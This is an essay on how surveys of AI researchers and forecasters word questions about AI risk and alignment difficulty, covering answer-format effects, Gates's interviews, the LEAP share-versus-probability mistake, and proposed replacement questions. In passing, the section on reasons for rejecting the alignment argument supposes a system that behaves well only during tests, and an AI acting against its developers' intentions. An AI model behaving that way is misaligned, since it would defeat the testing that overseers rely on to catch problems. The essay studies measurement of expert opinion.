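The second estimate is 600,000 times smaller than the first. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

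Karger and colleagues changed both the answer format and the examples at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. In the discussion of the announcement, some readers blamed the examples, and others thought the odds format itself makes people think of very rare events such as lottery wins. One reader suggested separating the two effects by giving some people the rare examples as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and others everyday examples as odds (1 in 6 for a roll of a die). Another expected experts to be less sensitive to the format than the public, and superforecasters less sensitive still, but pointed out that the effect was so large that their answers could also change a lot.

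Grace and colleagues think a similar effect might apply to AI researchers to some degree, though the researchers' quantitative training may protect them. They also found that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures, so further examples of risks would be unlikely to lower those people's answers drastically.

For questions about alignment, the answer format is most likely to distort forecasts near zero. Many Metaculus users gave the control problem a 1% chance of being solved before weak AGI, and 1% is the smallest whole percentage above zero. If the site had asked for odds, some of them might have answered 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The effect should be much weaker for forecasts near the middle of the range, since "1 in 2" and "50%" are both familiar. It doesn't apply to the 57% who called alignment harder than other problems, because they chose an answer from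 a list instead of estimating a probability.

### Why researchers rejected the alignment argument

Wording experiments show that people answer two versions of a question differently, but usually don't show why. Interviews let people explain their answers. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them selected at random from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and five recommended by others. The project's website, *Interviews*, has an analysis and 83 anonymised transcripts.

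Gates asked for opinions on the argument that "highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended them to", and that "this is dangerous". Gates's example was an AI chief executive whose owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Such wishes are currently difficult to turn into mathematical goals, and may remain so.

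Of the 95 researchers who responded, 55 said at some point that the argument was valid, and 58 said at some point that it wasn't. At least 18 must therefore have said both during one conversation, whereas a survey would have recorded only one answer from each.

One reason may be that the argument combines two claims. Someone can accept that the systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended but deny that this is dangerous. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* warns against such double-barrelled questions. The word "exactly" also sets a very high standard of success, as Russell's phrase "perfectly aligned" does in the AI Impacts survey.

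The analysis lists five common reasons for rejecting the argument. Each is a reason to think alignment is not hard in one particular sense, though some could apply to more than one sense.

| Reason for rejecting the argument | Closest meaning of difficulty | What the researcher might still believe |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will solve alignment problems in the normal course of AI development | Failure by default | The normal course includes a great deal of work |
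| Designers will not choose an objective function that causes the problem | Failure by default | Finding a safe objective takes skill |
| People will test the systems and add safeguards before release | Chance of success | Untested systems would often be misaligned |
| Humans have alignment problems too | Standard of success | AI will never do exactly what people intend |
| Perfect alignment isn't needed | Standard of success | Perfect alignment is impossible |

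Replies that cite the normal course of development are the hardest to classify. Some researchers may think that ordinary systems simply turn out aligned. Others may think that companies will work hard on alignment because customers demand it, which is a claim about the chance of success. The analysis describes these replies as very varied.

A researcher who trusts testing may agree that many systems would be misaligned if developers released them untested. She is optimistic because she expects people to catch the problem, like the respondents in Field's survey who believed that people can always turn AI off. If her tests failed to expose a system that behaves well only during tests, she would have to reconsider, even if she still thought training went wrong just as often.

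The comparison with humans also suggests a limit on how bad misalignment could be. People already live with employees, companies and governments whose goals differ from theirs, so a researcher may think that AI would be no worse. That depends on how powerful the AI is. A disloyal clerk does limited damage, but an equally disloyal AI running a country's banks might do far more.

None of the five reasons compares alignment with other problems in AI, since Gates didn't ask for a comparison. Someone who thinks perfect alignment is unnecessary could reject Gates's argument and still tell AI Impacts that the problem is "much harder" than others, if she takes "this problem" to mean perfect alignment. So the split opinions in the interviews and the 57% in the survey don't conflict. The interviews also show that someone who answers "easier" might be relying on good testing, low standards or an optimistic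 view of what happens by default, and the rating doesn't distinguish between these.

The list of reasons is more reliable than any count of how many people gave each one, because Gates didn't ask every participant every question. Also, one person other than the interviewer assigned most of the labels to the transcripts. Nobody checked all of these labels, and the labelling wasn't blind.

The interviews may also have changed the opinions they recorded. About five to six months later, 51% of the participants who answered a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Most had not heard of AI alignment beforehand, so many were forming an opinion as they spoke. Field's short texts barely changed his respondents' views, which suggests a long conversation with someone who answers objections may be more persuasive than a passage in a survey.

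### When a share of experts became a probability

People other than respondents also misread questions. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts about AI from experts, superforecasters and the public. According to the report, the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

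The 23% was the average predicted share of panellists who would choose rapid progress, not a probability that rapid progress would occur. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*, a forum post from the same month, quotes the question, which asked respondents to predict "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress at the end of 2030 "as best matching the general level of AI progress".

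A share and a probability can be very different. The post compares this to an election forecast, which might predict that a candidate will get 55% of the vote without giving her a 55% chance of winning. In the table, three invented experts all predict that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", assuming each reports the average share she expects.

| Expert | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Predicted share |
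|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| B | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 6% | 23% |

For expert B, for example, the calculation is:

(0.05 × 80%) + (0.95 × 20%) = 4% + 19% = 23%

Only expert A's predicted share equals her probability of rapid progress, because she expects the whole panel to judge correctly. Expert B thinks rapid progress is very unlikely but expects many panellists to believe it has happened when it hasn't. Expert C thinks it is as likely as not but doubts that the panel would recognise it.

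Respondents may not have reported average shares either. In the discussion, the post's author imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted since the forecast. Nearly all of them will know, so the share will be close to 0% or 100%. Someone who thinks there is a 49% chance of an eruption could answer 0%, the most likely result, or 49%, the average. If answers are scored by squared error, 49% is better, but few people are likely to work this out during a long survey.

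One of the LEAP report's authors defended the question. The author argued that reasonable people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario has happened, so no fact will settle a forecast of the scenario itself, whereas the institute can score forecasts of the panel's votes and reward accuracy. The author also argued that a whole panel's judgement is a good stand-in for the truth, and at first thought the results could still be reported as probabilities, with a note that they concerned the best match among three scenarios.

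By December 2, the institute had changed the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The new sentence is accurate, but readers can't work out from it how likely the experts think rapid progress is. If some respondents read the question as asking for a probability, as the report originally did, the average also mixes two kinds of answer.

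It is easy to make the same mistake with the Metaculus forecast of how many alignment experts will call techniques "sufficient" in 2029. The LEAP team could have avoided the problem by asking respondents separately for their own probability and for a forecast of the panel's votes. The vote forecasts could still be scored, and a gap between the two answers would show how much each expert trusts the panel.

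The post's author first complained that even the "slow" scenario came close to AGI and that respondents had no option for stagnation. The report's author replied that others would consider the slow scenario barely an improvement on current systems, and that some people thought it had already happened. People interpreted the same scenario differently even though it was described in detail.

### Three tools for finding the meaning

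Cognitive interviews are the most direct of the standard methods for finding out how people understand a survey question. A researcher asks a few people to think aloud as they answer the question, then asks follow-up questions about particular words. The method draws heavily on the work of the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who in 1980 set out the conditions under which people's reports of their own thoughts are useful data.

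Unlike Gates, the interviewer in a cognitive interview doesn't argue for a position. For the AI Impacts question on difficulty, she might ask:

- What did "hard" mean to you when you answered?
- Which other problems in AI did you think of?
- What would count as solving the problem, and for which AI systems?

Fifteen such interviews would probably be enough to find the common readings. If one person in five reads "hard" as failure by default, the chance that at least one of 15 interviewees does is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. But 15 interviews are too few to measure how common a reading is. If three of the 15 interviewees read "hard" this way, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48%.

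Grace and colleagues interviewed AI researchers and students to test the new questions for 2023. The question on difficulty dates from 2016, so it was not among them. General testing may also miss differences in how respondents read "hard", because two people can both find the word clear and mean different things by it.

All the AI Impacts wording experiments use **split samples**, in which respondents are randomly assigned to different versions of a question. Any difference between the groups beyond chance must therefore come from the versions. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many of these experiments in American surveys in the 1970s. In one, a repeat of a 1940 experiment, more people said the country should not "allow" speeches against democracy than said it should "forbid" them.

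The basic case for wording experiments is that a survey team has to try at least two versions of a question to tell how much its wording matters. A critic of the LEAP report made this point when the report's defenders saw no sign of bias in the answers. The LEAP team replied that it was already running framing tests within the panel.

About 1,389 people answered the alignment questions in 2023. Dividing them among five versions of the difficulty question, one for each meaning, would have put about 278 in each group, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 12 percentage points between two groups. But a split sample shows only whether two wordings produce different answers. If "how much work would it take?" and the original question both produced 57%, respondents might have read them the same way, or read them differently and produced the same result by chance.

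**Anchoring vignettes** address differences in how people use the same scale. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues set out the method in 2004. In one of their examples, Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did. Respondents also rated short descriptions of imaginary people with more or less political influence. When the researchers compared how each person rated themselves with how they rated the imaginary people, the order of the two countries reversed.

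For alignment, the vignettes could be invented research problems:

- **Problem 1:** 20 researchers could solve it in two years with known methods.
- **Problem 2:** 2,000 researchers would need ten years, and several new ideas.
- **Problem 3:** thousands of researchers have worked on it for decades, and nobody knows whether a solution exists.

Suppose two respondents both call alignment "harder" than other problems in AI, and rate the vignettes on the same scale.

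| | Respondent X | Respondent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | Easier | As hard |
| Problem 2 | As hard | Harder |
| Problem 3 | Harder | Much harder |
| Alignment | Harder | Harder |
| Alignment is level with | Problem 3 | Problem 2 |

X considers alignment as hard as a problem that may have no solution, and Y as hard as a large but manageable project, yet they would appear to agree in the survey's usual results.

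The method works only if respondents rate the vignettes and alignment on the same grounds and understand the vignettes alike. It won't work if someone rates the invented problems by the work they need but rates alignment by how often it fails without effort. The opposite readings of LEAP's slow scenario show that respondents can also understand the same description differently. Vignettes can therefore correct for differences in how readily people use the word "harder", but a survey team first needs to settle what the word refers to.

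### Replacement questions

The simplest remedy is to ask about each meaning separately. All respondents would first read a definition like this: *These questions are about AI systems that can do any computer-based job as well as an expert. Count such a system as aligned if it never knowingly acts against its developers' intentions in a way that kills anyone or causes more than $1 billion of damage.* The questions could then be:

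- **Failure by default:** Suppose companies train these systems only to please customers, including on customers' ratings, and nobody does any other work on alignment. How likely is it that the first such systems will be misaligned?
- **Effort required:** Suppose there is no deadline. How many more years would 1,000 researchers need for an even chance of finding a way to align these systems? (Respondents can also answer that no amount of time would be enough.)
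- **Relative difficulty:** Would aligning these systems take more or less work from today than each of three projects: building a robot that can run a household, building an AI system that learns a new job as quickly as a person, and making today's language models ten times cheaper to run?
- **Chance of success:** Given the effort you expect people actually to make, how likely is it that the first such systems will be aligned?
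- **Standard of success:** What is the least you would require before calling the alignment problem solved? (The answers would range from today's chatbots usually following instructions to systems far more capable than people never acting against their developers' intentions.)

The wording about customers' ratings counts ordinary RLHF as part of the default, so respondents don't have to decide whether it belongs there. Removing the deadline lets them estimate the amount of work separately from the date of advanced AI. Naming three projects gives all respondents the same comparison class, although the survey team would have to keep the same three in later rounds and allow for progress on them when comparing results.

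To learn how people had read the original question, the team could ask it first and the replacements afterwards. The table shows five invented respondents. Each cell gives a respondent's reply to a replacement question, then the answer she would give to the original if she took it to mean the same thing.

| Respondent | Failure by default | Effort required | Relative difficulty | Chance of success |
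|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%: harder | 2 years: easier | Less work than all three: easier | 91%: easier |
| B | 90%: harder | 2 years: easier | Less work than all three: easier | 20%: harder |
| C | 10%: easier | 80 years: harder | Less work than all three: easier | 90%: easier |
| D | 10%: easier | 2 years: easier | More work than all three: harder | 92%: easier |
| E | 95%: harder | 80 years: harder | More work than all three: harder | 10%: harder |

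Respondent A is much like the imagined researcher who thinks that alignment usually fails without effort but needs only a modest programme. If people like her call alignment "harder" in the original question, they are thinking of failure by default. If they call it "easier" while people like B call it "harder", both groups are thinking of the chance of success, since B differs from A only in expecting that companies won't do the work. The answers of people like C would show that they had effort in mind, and those of people like D would show that they had compared alignment with problems similar to the three projects.

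Respondent E calls alignment "harder" on every reading of the question, so her answer doesn't show which one she used. Even hundreds of respondents like her would not clarify what the 57% means. The team would learn most from respondents who answer "harder" to some of the replacement questions but not others.

Real respondents would not all read the question the same way. If 30% of the people like A answered "harder", a rough estimate would be that 30% of them had read the question as being about failure by default. The answers of people like B, C and D would give estimates for the other readings in the same way. The estimates are rough because some people answer carelessly, and because people with different beliefs may tend to read the question differently.

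The question on the standard of success needs a separate comparison, between two groups that resemble A in all their other replies. One group would call alignment solved if the systems in the definition were aligned, and the other would require perfect obedience from systems far more capable than people. If only the stricter group calls alignment "harder" in the original question, respondents were using their own standards of success to answer it.

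People may adjust their later answers to fit their first. Someone who has just called alignment "much harder" might raise her estimate of the work it needs to appear consistent, and she would then seem to have taken "harder" to mean "needing more work". The team could check this by giving a random half of respondents the replacement questions first. If that half gave lower estimates of the work, the original question had influenced the other half's later answers.

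The replacement questions would need their own cognitive interviews. The definition of alignment excludes harms that no system intends, but a respondent who worries mainly about chatbots inventing facts may ignore the definition and answer about that instead. The word "knowingly" will also trouble respondents who doubt that an AI system knows things. Interviews could show whether these respondents still give usable answers or whether the questions need to describe the behaviour without that word.
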